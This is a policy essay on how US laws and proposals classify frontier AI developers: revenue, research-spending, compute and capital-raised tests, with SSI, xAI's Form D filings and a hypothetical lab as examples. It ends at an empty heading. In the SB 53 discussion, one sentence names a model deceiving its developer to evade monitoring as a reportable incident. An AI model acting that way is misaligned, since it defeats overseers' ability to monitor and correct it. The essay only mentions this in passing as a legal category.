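# Classifying frontier AI developers by capital raised and compute commitments

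## Why revenue tests can miss a frontier developer

Several American AI safety laws and bills reserve their heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. That rule rests on the assumption that a company able to build one of the most capable AI models will already be selling something. Safe Superintelligence (SSI), a laboratory co-founded by former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever in June 2024, does not fit that assumption. SSI had reportedly raised about $3 billion by April 2025. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), notes that SSI had neither revenue nor a product when investors valued it at $32 billion that year.

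SSI's funding has since more than doubled. In July 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia took a substantial stake. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reports that SSI still had no product and expected the money to increase its compute, the hardware on which it trains and runs models, tenfold within twelve months. Press figures for the total raised differ. *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (Globes, 2026) puts it at $7 billion, about $5 billion of it from Nvidia. *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh) cites The Economist's figure of $8 billion, which is the sum of the earlier $3 billion and Nvidia's $5 billion.

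SSI's lack of revenue is deliberate. The company says it will release no product until it has built superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms experts in nearly every field, according to JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*, citing The Wall Street Journal. That plan may have changed. According to Globes, one of SSI's investors expected a first language model within days in late August 2026, but no launch seems to have followed by early October.

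SSI is an extreme case of a fairly common type. Singh reports that The Economist counted 29 research-first laboratories founded over two years, that they had raised $23 billion in total, and that fewer than 35% had released anything commercial. Quite possibly, only a few of the 29 intend to train a frontier model.

### What California requires, and of whom

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). The definitions below come from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the act in an online archive of AI laws.

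A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each operation, or FLOP, is a single addition or multiplication. One chip that sustained 10^15 operations a second would need over three thousand years to finish, and ten thousand such chips would need about four months. Later training that adapts an existing model counts towards the total. A company qualifies once it has started a training run with plans to exceed the threshold, but not if it has only raised the money and bought the chips.

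A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates are entities that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share its controlling owner. A laboratory inside a big corporate group therefore can't avoid the classification by keeping separate accounts. Investing in a developer doesn't by itself make a company an affiliate. Nvidia's sales would count toward SSI's revenue only if Nvidia controlled SSI, and $5 billion is unlikely to buy control of a company that investors had already valued at $32 billion.

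Most of the duties concern catastrophic risk, which is roughly a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

| | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers, in addition |
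|---|---|---|
| Safety planning | No duty | Write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk and for securing unreleased models; review it yearly |
| Releasing a model | Publish a short report: contact details, release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions | Add summaries of the risk assessments, their results and the part outside evaluators played |
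| Using a model internally | No duty | Send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any risk assessments, every three months or on another reasonable schedule |
| Critical safety incidents | Report to the Office within 15 days; alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | Nothing further |
| Public statements | Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | Make none about compliance with the framework |
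| Staff who handle safety risks | Do not silence them or retaliate when they report dangers; tell them their rights | Provide an anonymous internal reporting channel |
| Civil penalties under the act | None | Up to $1 million per violation, in a suit by the Attorney General |

Not all the duties in the middle column would apply to a company with SSI's business plan. A developer must publish the public report when it makes a model available to third parties, but not when it shares the model mainly for development or evaluation. A laboratory that releases no models therefore doesn't have to publish one. The one duty that suits such a laboratory, regularly summarizing risks from internal use, applies only to large developers.

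A developer below the revenue line must still report incidents, be honest about catastrophic risk and comply with the staff protections. Most of the listed incidents involve harm that has already happened, such as a death after someone steals a model. The exception is a model that deceives its own developer to evade monitoring, outside a test, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. The act provides no civil penalty if such a developer fails to report. Its employees can sue over retaliation, which may be the more practical constraint.

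All of this supposes that SSI has begun a run above 10^26 operations. It has published no research results, so outsiders can't tell.

### How the line reached $500 million

In early July 2025, SB 53 applied to anyone who had trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, regardless of revenue. In its 16 July analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) recorded an agreement to add a second condition, annual gross revenue above $100 million. The committee wanted to spare smaller start-ups. It also cited a working group that Newsom had convened after vetoing an earlier bill, SB 1047. The group had called compute an imperfect basis for deciding whom to regulate, best used as a cheap first screen. For the $100 million figure, the committee pointed to a transparency framework that the AI developer Anthropic had described nine days earlier.

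By September the revenue threshold was $500 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), in its analysis of 11 September, listed the increase among several changes that narrowed the bill to answer its opponents, along with the removal of independent audits and a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The same round of amendments created two tiers, in which developers below the threshold kept some baseline duties and the remaining duties applied only to "better-resourced" developers. The bill therefore used revenue as a proxy for resources. The stated reasons for the threshold concern burden and opposition, and do not include the cost of training a frontier model.

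Three opponents, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations, then objected that the revenue threshold left out too many developers. They wrote that small developers, such as the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, can also build dangerous models. They quoted the Governor's working group, which had cautioned against tests based on a developer's general characteristics. The group wrote that such tests "may inadvertently ignore key players" and may also cover large companies from other industries that are only experimenting with AI.

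The trade groups had their own reasons for attacking the bill. DeepSeek is also a weak example because it was known for training with comparatively little compute, so the 10^26 threshold might have excluded it regardless of its revenue. The experts' warning is harder to dismiss because the bill's author had set out to implement their report.

Other lawmakers have used the same $500 million threshold. New York's RAISE Act began with a test based on training costs, but its amended version uses the threshold. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (Mondaq, April 2026). Illinois' SB 315 and the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 2026 federal draft, also include the threshold.

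By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the state's definitions. The Legislature makes the decision. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General change the scope by regulation, but the September amendments removed that power. In the AGORA text, the department's aim for the definition of a large frontier developer is to reach "well-resourced" firms, and revenue is not part of that aim. The department must consider whether a company can tell before training that a definition covers it, how simple the test is, and whether anyone other than the developer can verify the result. These are sensible criteria for judging both the revenue test and any replacement.

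### The case for revenue

Revenue does well on the first two counts. Every business records its sales for tax purposes and for its own managers. Accountants have settled rules for measuring sales, and courts have long experience with disputes about them. SB 53 uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, so a developer planning a training run can look up the figure that decides its status.

A revenue threshold also protects young companies. In a letter of support reprinted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Anthropic praised the bill for exempting smaller companies that are less likely to build powerful models. This reasoning has some merit, because a company with $500 million in revenue can pay people to write safety frameworks and probably has many users whom a faulty model could harm. Most start-ups with low revenue also have limited resources.

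One weakness of a revenue test is that journalists and rivals often can't check the figure. A regulator can demand it, but a private American company usually doesn't have to publish its accounts. The public knows about SSI's revenue only from press reports.

The larger problem is that a developer with low revenue can still have ample resources. Investors can fund a frontier model as customers can, and they can do it sooner. The Legislature acknowledged in the act's findings that models from smaller companies may come to pose significant catastrophic risk, and that new legislation may then be necessary.

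### Five figures for one company

Revenue may be a poor measure of a developer's resources. There are at least four other measures, which news reports often confuse with one another. A hypothetical company helps show how they differ.

Halden Labs opens in 2025 with $500 million from its first investors. In January 2026 it raises $2 billion by selling new shares amounting to a tenth of the company. In July it signs a four-year contract to rent AI chips at $400 million a year. In 2026 it pays $200 million for the first six months of that rental and spends $150 million on researchers and data. One pilot customer pays it $15 million.

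| Figure at the end of 2026 | Amount | What it measures | Above $500 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $15 million | Sales to customers during the year | No |
| Research spending | $350 million | The year's outlay on developing models | No |
| Compute commitment | $1.6 billion | The full value of the signed rental contract | Yes |
| Capital raised | $2.5 billion | Everything investors have put in so far | Yes |
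| Valuation | $20 billion | The price of the latest shares, applied to the whole company | Yes |

Under SB 53, Halden could start a run above 10^26 operations tomorrow and still not be a large frontier developer.

Valuation is the largest of the three figures but the least useful here. Halden's $20 billion valuation is calculated from the $2 billion that investors paid for a tenth of the company. Capital raised is closer to what Halden has to spend, although some of it has been spent by the end of the year. The compute commitment is the most directly connected with training, but a company can use rented chips to serve customers instead, and the contract price alone doesn't show how the chips are used.

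The figures also overlap, because the $200 million in rent is included in research spending, is part of the $1.6 billion commitment and came out of the capital raised. Adding those three figures would count it three times. In 2027 Halden will owe a full year's rent, so if its other costs stay level, its research spending will reach $550 million and cross a $500 million threshold without any new decision by the company.

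### Missed firms and false alarms

Any such test can miss a frontier developer (a missed firm) or cover a company that isn't one (a false alarm). A higher threshold generally produces more missed firms, and a lower one more false alarms.

Under SB 53, a company must pass the compute test before its revenue matters, so the revenue test can remove companies from the upper tier but can't add a supermarket chain that is experimenting with chatbots. The working group's worry about established companies therefore applies only to a revenue test used alone. If California kept the compute test but replaced revenue with capital raised, it would miss fewer frontier developers and still run little risk of including the wrong companies, provided the regulator is willing to wait until training has begun.

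A revenue test may identify a frontier developer too late. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection observed that the most serious risks may emerge well before a developer releases a model. A large training run produces a model worth stealing, so the company needs its security in place before the run ends. Staff may also use a new model internally long before customers see it. A regulator that first learns of a developer after the run has lost the chance to ask about security or internal use in advance.

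Funding and compute contracts are visible before training starts, because a developer has to secure chips before it can train on them. Looking this early also produces more false alarms. A company may buy chips to rent them out, raise billions to build a robot, or change its plans, and at that stage there is no compute test to filter it out. How much this matters depends on what the regulator then demands. A company can easily answer a letter asking whether it intends to train above 10^26 operations, but writing a full safety framework is mostly wasted effort if it never trains a large model.

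SSI's timetable illustrates the delay a revenue test can cause. If SSI meets its target, its compute will have grown tenfold by the summer of 2027. Even if it also starts selling and takes in more than $500 million that year, which would be remarkably fast, California's heavier duties would not apply to it until January 2028.

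## Spending and compute tests that lawmakers and companies have proposed

Developers usually pay for training long before they earn revenue from the model. Several proposals therefore measure a developer's spending, either on AI research as a whole or on training particular models. New York's legislature passed a test of this kind in June 2025, but the state replaced it with California's revenue threshold in March 2026.

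### A billion dollars of research

Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor, make a detailed case for a research spending test in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Such a test covers a company once its annual spending on AI research and development passes a set sum. Their sample statute would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on "covered" research in the previous calendar year, or who plans to spend more than that in the current one.

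Covered research is work intended to develop or train advanced models on large and varied datasets. Its express or foreseeable aim must be a model that can handle a wide range of intellectual tasks, with adaptability or reasoning at least comparable to a typical person's. Developing a bank's fraud detector wouldn't count, and neither would buying chips only to rent them out. The sample text includes no minimum for training compute and no revenue test.

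The clause about plans matters most for a company like SSI. If a laboratory budgets $1.2 billion for this research in January, the statute covers the laboratory from January, possibly before it has trained a large model. The sample text doesn't require anyone to report a budget, so a regulator would need separate authority to ask for one.

Ball and Ramakrishnan treat the wording as an illustration. Lawmakers could change the sum, count only spending on compute, or combine the two. Ball and Ramakrishnan also leave the duties open. A covered developer might only have to disclose its riskiest activities and any dangerous abilities it finds in its models. At the other extreme, it might face licensing and continuous inspection, as nuclear power plants do.

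The paper's main argument for regulating the firm is that some risks don't belong to any one model. A developer could let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. A rule about the properties of models wouldn't cover either failure. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with financial firms, whose products change constantly and can become dangerous overnight because something went wrong elsewhere in the business. American law often regulates financial firms as whole entities, but it approves drugs one at a time because a drug rarely becomes riskier after it leaves the factory.

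Supporters also favor spending tests because company budgets change more slowly than training methods and are easier for legislators to follow. The paper estimates that five to ten American firms are at the frontier. A high spending threshold would let a small regulator concentrate on those firms and leave start-ups alone.

Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their test may cover too few developers. If dangerous abilities spread widely, a model well behind the frontier could help someone build a biological weapon, and its maker might spend far less than $1 billion. They argue that regulating the largest firms would still be necessary, but admit they have no very good answer for everyone else. They don't discuss well-funded laboratories that are still growing, which can also fall below the threshold.

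### Anthropic's "and" and "or"

*The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), which the AI developer Anthropic published on the same day as that paper, gives two examples of thresholds that the company had discussed internally: annual revenue of around $100 million, or research or capital spending of around $1 billion a year. A developer of the most capable models would have to meet only one of these to be covered. It would then have to publish a framework for handling severe risks and a summary of its tests on each model, and lying about following the framework would be illegal.

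Capital spending here means buying things that last, such as chips and buildings, and is separate from capital raised from investors. Including it helps a test treat laboratories that buy chips and those that rent them alike, which a test of research spending alone might not do. Accountants spread the cost of purchased chips over several years, so a laboratory that buys $1.2 billion of chips in one year may report only a fraction of that as research expense that year, whereas one that rents the same chips reports the rent as it falls due.

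SB 53 took up the revenue half of this suggestion but never the spending half, which would have reached a company without sales.

Anthropic (2026) returned to the subject in June 2026 with a longer framework, written mainly for the US federal government. A developer would have to meet two conditions:

- it develops models that require more than 10^25 FLOP of training; and
- it earns more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

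The compute threshold is a tenth of California's. The revenue threshold counts only sales derived from AI, so a supermarket group that trained a large model would not have its grocery sales counted.

SB 53 places a company in its upper tier only if it passes both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold, so a laboratory without sales is never included, however much it spends. Anthropic's 2026 test requires a company to pass the compute threshold and either the revenue threshold or a spending threshold. A laboratory without sales is therefore covered if it trains a large enough model and spends more than $1 billion a year.

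Although meeting either financial threshold is enough, the test still misses some developers that are plainly not small businesses. A developer with $400 million in AI revenue and $900 million in research spending meets neither threshold.

The duties in the 2026 framework are heavier than California's. A covered developer would publish a risk report at least every six months, certify each year that it follows its own safety framework, and regularly engage an independent evaluator. A government agency would review the criteria for coverage at least annually. Anthropic also wants civil penalties to scale with global annual revenue. But a developer covered because of its spending could have no revenue, and its fine would then be zero. A legislature that adopted both the spending test and revenue-based penalties would need a minimum fine or another base, such as research spending.

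Anthropic is well above all of these thresholds, so it has an interest in which competitors they cover. The alternative spending test would cover a rich competitor that sells nothing. But raising the suggested revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million exempts more of Anthropic's smaller competitors, which is inconsistent with simply trying to burden them. Anthropic says it based the thresholds on its current understanding of what training a dangerous model requires, but it shows no calculation behind the $1 billion figure. A regulator would want a calculation from someone with less at stake.

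### New York's test of training costs

New York's original RAISE Act used a narrower measure than research spending. The version that passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), defined a "large developer" as one that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training such models. Because the total was cumulative rather than annual, a company that crossed the threshold could never fall back below it.

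The test depends mainly on its definition of compute cost, which covers only the final training run and excludes experiments, abandoned attempts and salaries. The developer makes a reasonable assessment of this cost using average published prices for cloud computing in the United States when training began. A large discount from a supplier therefore wouldn't lower the figure. This is an advantage when classifying laboratories whose investors also sell them chips, but the test is weakened by having the developer calculate the figure itself.

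This version of the act defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, so training a single one also put a company over the $100 million total. The act also counted a model distilled from a frontier model, meaning a smaller model trained with the help of the larger one, if it cost more than $5 million. The total therefore had a separate effect only for companies that used distillation. A company that made only distilled models costing $6 million each would have needed seventeen of them to become a large developer.

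The passed text counts only the final training runs of frontier models toward the $100 million, and most start-ups never train such a model. *Protect New York's Tech Economy*, a campaign page from the industry group American Innovators Network, wrongly claimed that the total included all of a company's research over its entire life, so that every start-up would eventually be covered. The group was right that the total never resets, and a small developer that trained a frontier model every few years would have stayed covered in the years between.

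A covered developer had to write and publish a safety protocol before deploying a frontier model, and could not deploy one that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. "Deploy" included the developer's own use of the model, except for purposes such as training, development and evaluation. The penalty was up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* named Sutskever's company as an example of a developer without revenue that the test could cover. The company would still have had to train a large enough model before the test applied to it.

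### Why New York changed its mind

Both houses of New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act on 12 June 2025 (Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI*). In December, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing its entire text with language taken almost word for word from SB 53. Lapowsky pointed out at the time, in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, that this would exempt developers with powerful models but little revenue from major provisions. Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December after agreeing on amendments with legislators, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

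Her official explanation gives no reason to base the threshold on sales rather than training costs. In the memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", which is a complaint about vague duties, not the threshold. The legislative findings in the replacement, the New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026), don't give a reason either, and they lack California's acknowledgement about smaller companies' models.

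The clearest public argument for the change was uniformity. Julie Samuels, who leads the trade group Tech:NYC, said in City & State's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025) that matching California would create a national standard. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic also saw value in two large states having similar laws. Uniformity saves companies work, but it would have justified copying any threshold California chose, so New York's decision adds no independent evidence that revenue is the better measure.

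Lobbying may have played a part. One of Lapowsky's anonymous sources guessed that an industry-funded political committee had frightened Governor Hochul by running an advertisement against the bill's sponsor. Hochul's spokesperson replied that campaign donations have no effect on government decisions.

Under the new version, an office within New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee the law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the office may impose additional reporting or publication requirements, which it could perhaps use to ask smaller frontier developers about their spending. Moving those developers into the upper tier would presumably require new legislation. The office must send the legislature any recommended changes each year from 2028.

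### One laboratory under each test

Halden Labs, the hypothetical company with $2.5 billion from investors and almost no sales, shows how much these designs differ. It will spend $550 million on research in 2027, including $400 million to rent chips. If it uses all those chips for a single four-month run that passes 10^26 operations, the run will cost about $133 million at Halden's contract price.

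Suppose instead that Halden triples its rented capacity on 1 January 2027, at the same price per chip. Its rent rises to $1.2 billion and its research spending to $1.35 billion. In the table, Halden is assumed to train a model with more than 10^26 operations in either case, and its sales are assumed to remain negligible.

| Test | Halden spending $550 million | Halden spending $1.35 billion |
|---|---|---|
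| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, upper tier | No | No |
| Original RAISE Act | Yes, after the training run | Yes, after the training run |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan | No | Yes, from January, because of its plans |
| Anthropic, July 2025 | No | Yes, probably from late September, when spending passes $1 billion |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | No | Yes, on the same timing if it is already developing a large model |

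A research spending test can still miss a laboratory without revenue. A $1 billion threshold excludes the smaller Halden, which has enough money to train a model that California would call frontier. New York's original test covers that company, but only once the model exists. Lowering the research spending threshold to $500 million would cover it earlier, but would also cover more companies whose research never leads to a frontier model.

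### Rules that apply before training ends

An earlier version of the New York State Senate bill would have avoided the delay by covering anyone who set out to train a model that would make them a large developer once it was finished. Before training began, they would have had to write a safety protocol, without the detailed testing sections, and send the state a copy. The version that passed did not include this duty. The 2026 replacement partly restored the idea. Like California's law, it covers a developer that has begun a training run and intends to exceed 10^26 operations.

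Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, powerful general-purpose models. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power. Until the department set its own definition, a cluster counted if its machines sat in one data centre, had network links faster than 100 gigabits a second, and could theoretically perform 10^20 operations a second. A cluster at that threshold could complete 10^26 operations in about twelve days at its theoretical maximum, and in a few weeks at realistic speeds.

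In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making the reporting quarterly. Companies would have had to declare any training run above 10^26 operations, or any qualifying cluster, under way or planned within the next six months. The proposal would also have raised the network speed threshold for clusters to 300 gigabits a second. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finalized the rule.

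The two kinds of report in that scheme would have worked differently for finding a laboratory like SSI. A cluster report comes mainly from the owner of the machines, often a cloud company with hundreds of customers, and need not reveal who will train which models. The report on planned training comes from the developer itself, requires no revenue or spending figures, and could be completed in an afternoon.

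The European Union still requires developers to give notice before training ends if they expect a model to cross a compute threshold. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, and the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model meets that condition or the provider learns that it will. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 expect providers to estimate the total before the main training run starts, because they have to reserve computing capacity in advance anyway. However, the act applies to models placed on the European market, so a laboratory that intends to release nothing may fall outside it.

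### Should the law count the firm or the model?

People who prefer model-level tests object that a firm's size is a poor guide to what it is building. Newsom's expert group warned about tests based on firm size in the California Report on Frontier AI Policy of June 2025. Ball and Ramakrishnan have a partial reply, which is that spending on a defined kind of AI research is much more specific than headcount or total sales, so a carmaker with a chatbot project wouldn't qualify. A spending test could still miss developers, as the group feared, because some laboratories will do more with $300 million than others do with $1 billion.

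The argument for counting training compute is that it describes the model itself and that a developer can estimate it in advance. Ball and Ramakrishnan respond with the example of OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that outperformed many larger ones in mathematics and coding, partly by computing for longer when a user asked a question. Its training almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations. They also say that a legislature would first have to decide whether to count the compute used for generating artificial training data, for failed runs, and for models that keep learning after release. Two states with the same threshold could decide differently, and a developer near the threshold would have a reason to choose the more convenient answer.

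A research spending test resolves some of these puzzles, since generating data and rerunning a failed experiment are both obviously research. The test is harder to apply when a developer uses the same chips for research and for customers at different times, because someone must then divide the cost between the two. A laboratory with no customers has almost nothing to divide, so research spending is easiest to measure in the companies that a revenue test misses. That seems to me a stronger argument for a research spending test than any that Ball and Ramakrishnan make.

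A test based on dangerous capabilities would come closest to measuring the concern itself, and Anthropic's 2026 framework suggests that such a test may eventually make sense as the compute needed to train a dangerous model falls. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that researchers still disagree about how to measure these capabilities, and that a developer could avoid regulation by not looking for them. A capability test also can't be run until a model exists, so regulators can't use it to decide which laboratories to watch in the months before.

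The proposals can be combined. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a law could use a model's training compute to decide which firms it covers and then regulate the whole firm. Requiring both high compute and high spending, as Anthropic now suggests, covers fewer companies that pose little risk, but it revives disputes about how to count operations and lets a developer avoid coverage by staying under either threshold. Requiring only one of the two would miss fewer developers but burden more low-risk companies.

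None of these tests counts capital raised. The $2.5 billion Halden has raised affects the results only as Halden spends it or, under Ball and Ramakrishnan's wording, plans to spend it within the year.

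## Capital raised and what SEC Form D reveals

A law that counted capital raised would need to define the total and use a record that someone other than the developer could check. In the United States, the nearest thing to an official record is Form D, a short notice that a company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) after selling shares or debt privately.

### What belongs in the total

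Capital raised is the running total of money a company has received from investors, including loans, so it never falls. The hypothetical Halden Labs would still show $2.5 billion after spending every dollar. This hardly matters for a young laboratory, because most of its money arrived recently. But a $500 million capital test would still cover a company that raised $600 million in 2021 and has $20 million left, even though it can't pay for a large training run. A legislature could count only the money raised in the past two or three years, or ask for the cash balance.

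Some laboratories have no funding rounds to count. Google DeepMind, for example, belongs to Alphabet, which can pay for training out of advertising revenue. A revenue test like SB 53's handles this case well because it includes affiliates' revenue. A law that replaced the revenue test with a capital test could miss laboratories inside the richest technology groups, so it would be safer to cover developers that meet either test.

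Debt can pay for chips just as equity can, but published totals treat it inconsistently. In July 2025 Elon Musk's AI company xAI raised $5 billion in equity and $5 billion in debt, according to Sacra, a private research vendor. Sacra's total of about $17 billion for that month seems to include the debt, while a later total of $22.13 billion leaves it out. The law firm Davis Polk describes what seem to be the debt's two main parts in *xAI $3 billion senior secured notes offering* and *xAI $2 billion term loan facility*. The notes carry 12.5% interest, or $375 million a year. A statute that counts debt also has to deal with refinancing, since a company that borrows $2 billion to repay an older $2 billion loan has borrowed $4 billion in all but had only $2 billion to spend.

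Other transactions look like fundraising but bring in no cash. Sacra records a $300 million secondary sale of xAI shares in 2025, in which the buyers' money went to existing shareholders rather than to xAI. In March 2025, xAI bought the social network X entirely with shares, in a deal that valued X at $33 billion after its debts. If a law counted any "money or other value" received for shares, that purchase would add $33 billion to xAI's total, even though it raised no cash for chips.

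### What Form D asks

A company that sells securities in the United States must either register the sale, which means publishing a prospectus, or qualify for an exemption. Regulation D contains the best-known exemptions. Its Rule 506 lets a company raise any amount from accredited investors, roughly institutions and wealthy individuals. The company may not advertise under Rule 506(b), but may under Rule 506(c) if it verifies that every buyer is accredited.

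A company that uses these exemptions must file Form D within 15 calendar days of the first sale in each new offering, according to eCFR's *Form D, notice of sales of securities under Regulation D*. The 15 days start when the first investor is irrevocably committed by contract, as the SEC explains in *Filing and Amending a Form D Notice* (2017), so a notice can be due before any money has moved. Some companies file earlier and enter zero as the amount sold, according to National Law Review. Filing is free, and anyone can read the notice on EDGAR, the SEC's online database. The company can't ask the SEC to keep any of the required information confidential and generally can't withdraw the notice, according to SEC staff answers reprinted in Dunshee's *Form D* (2026).

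The main entries, from the copy in Forms Workflow's *Form D Notice Of Sale Of Securities Pursuant To Regulation D*, are these:

| Entry | What the company gives | Use in finding a frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and related persons | Legal name, address, state and year of incorporation, executives, directors | Good for spotting a new company with well-known founders |
| Industry | One box from a fixed list | Weak: no box for AI, so a laboratory might tick "Other Technology" |
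| Revenue range | From "No Revenues" to "Over $100,000,000", or "Decline to Disclose" | Can't show whether revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Type of security | Equity, debt, options and so on; whether the offering is part of a merger | Helps separate new cash from shares issued to buy another company |
| Offering and sales amounts | Total offered, amount sold, amount remaining | The main evidence of capital raised |
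| Investors | How many have invested | Doesn't identify them |
| Use of proceeds | Only the amount going to the named executives, directors and promoters | Nothing on chips, salaries or training |

The revenue entry can help identify companies that SB 53's upper tier misses, such as a laboratory that ticks "No Revenues" and enters $2 billion as sold. The SEC publishes the notices in bulk each quarter as its *Form D Data Sets*, so an analyst could search for that combination nationwide, though a company could easily avoid the search by ticking "Decline to Disclose".

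Form D requires no financial statements or audit, and nobody outside the company has to check the figures. An authorized person signs the notice, which carries a warning that intentional misstatements are a federal crime. If investors pay partly in something other than cash, the company enters its own good-faith valuation, according to SEC staff guidance that PwC reproduces. The form's header gives an average completion time of four hours.

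A larger weakness is that the notice goes out of date. A company must correct material mistakes and report many kinds of change, but the rule in eCFR exempts changes in revenue, the number of investors and the amount sold, as well as increases of up to 10% in the total offering amount. Once the offering has ended, the company need not report later changes. Only an offering still open after a year needs an annual amendment, which must bring every entry up to date. In many cases, therefore, the public record shows a round only as it stood in its first two weeks.

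### xAI's notice of December 2023

xAI filed a Form D on 5 December 2023, five months after Musk launched the company. Estimates of how much capital it had raised differ depending on which line of the form one uses.

xAI filed under its legal name, X.AI Corp., which someone searching for "xAI" could overlook. The company reported a $1 billion offering, of which it had sold just under $135 million and had about $865 million left to sell, according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk's AI start-up xAI looks to raise $1 billion, filing shows*. Four investors had bought equity, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk-backed AI startup X.AI files for $1 billion equity offering* reports.

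On those lines alone, xAI had raised about 13% of its target. But in the form's clarification box, xAI wrote that it had a "binding and enforceable agreement" to sell the whole remainder. Press interpretations of the form differed. *Elon Musk seeks to raise $1 billion for xAI* (Wagner, 2023) described a company looking for investors, whereas The Decoder suggested that xAI might already have the full amount. Musk wrote the next day that xAI was not raising money "right now", which is compatible with the form if buyers had already signed for everything. It is unclear why xAI listed money under contract as unsold, though investors may have agreed to pay in later instalments.

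If a law had covered every AI developer that had raised more than $500 million, xAI would have been well below the threshold by amount sold and well above it by total offering. The total offering is a poor basis for a legal duty because it may be only what the company hopes to raise. The amount sold is firmer but can lag behind the money the company can count on. Signed commitments seem the best measure for a regulator that wants early warning, but Form D has no line for them, and xAI disclosed its agreement in a box that companies can leave blank.

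xAI had no duty to update the amount sold in that notice as the remaining $865 million came in, unless something else required an amendment. Exactly a year after filing it, xAI filed another notice, *Form D* (2024), which the SEC's index lists as a new notice under Rule 506(b), not as an amendment. Anyone adding up xAI's capital from EDGAR would have to combine several notices and decide for each whether to use the amount sold or the amount offered.

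Even then, the sum could omit the $5 billion of debt. Davis Polk names X.AI LLC and X.AI Co Issuer Corp. as the issuers of the notes, and neither is the company that filed in 2023 and 2024. The $2 billion loan also went to X.AI LLC, and an ordinary bank loan usually isn't a security, so it wouldn't require a Form D from any company.

### Raising money lawfully without a Form D

Regulation D is a safe harbor that guarantees an exemption to any company that meets a set of clear conditions. A company can instead rely directly on Section 4(a)(2) of the Securities Act, which exempts sales that involve no public offering and requires no federal notice. According to Hanley and Yu's *Strategic Regulatory Non-Disclosure*, investors in such a sale must be sophisticated enough to judge the investment or able to bear its risk, must have access to the sort of information a prospectus contains, and must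 agree not to resell to the public. A laboratory selling shares to Nvidia and a few large funds could plausibly meet these conditions.

Rule 506 spares a company from registering its offering in each state, but Section 4(a)(2) does not, so a company that relies on Section 4(a)(2) generally needs a separate exemption in each state where it sells. This is a nuisance for a start-up with eighty investors in twenty states, but only a small amount of legal work for a laboratory with four investors in California.

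Section 4(a)(2) also serves as a fallback. Under Regulation D (eCFR), failing to meet the terms of Rule 506(b) creates no presumption against using the statutory exemption. A company that planned to use Regulation D but did not meet its requirements may still have made a lawful sale.

Sales to investors outside the United States fall under Regulation S, which doesn't involve Form D. If a Californian laboratory takes $1 billion from a fund in Abu Dhabi and $200 million from American investors, its notice may cover only the $200 million. SEC staff confirm that foreign companies may use Regulation D when they sell to Americans (Buchalter, *SEC Issues Modified CDI's on Private Placements and Offering Exemptions*), so a few foreign laboratories could appear on EDGAR, but one that raises all its money in China or France has no reason to file.

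Regulation D covers only a company's own sales, so the company doesn't report on Form D when employees sell their shares to a fund. This omission helps a regulator measure capital raised, because these secondary sales can inflate press totals.

State regulators may hold records that a federal search would miss. Hanley and Yu note that every state except Florida requires companies that file a Rule 506 notice with the SEC to send the state a copy. Companies that rely on Section 4(a)(2) may have to notify the states too. For its yearly review of SB 53, California's Department of Technology could start by asking the state's securities regulator what records it has.

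### The penalty for not filing

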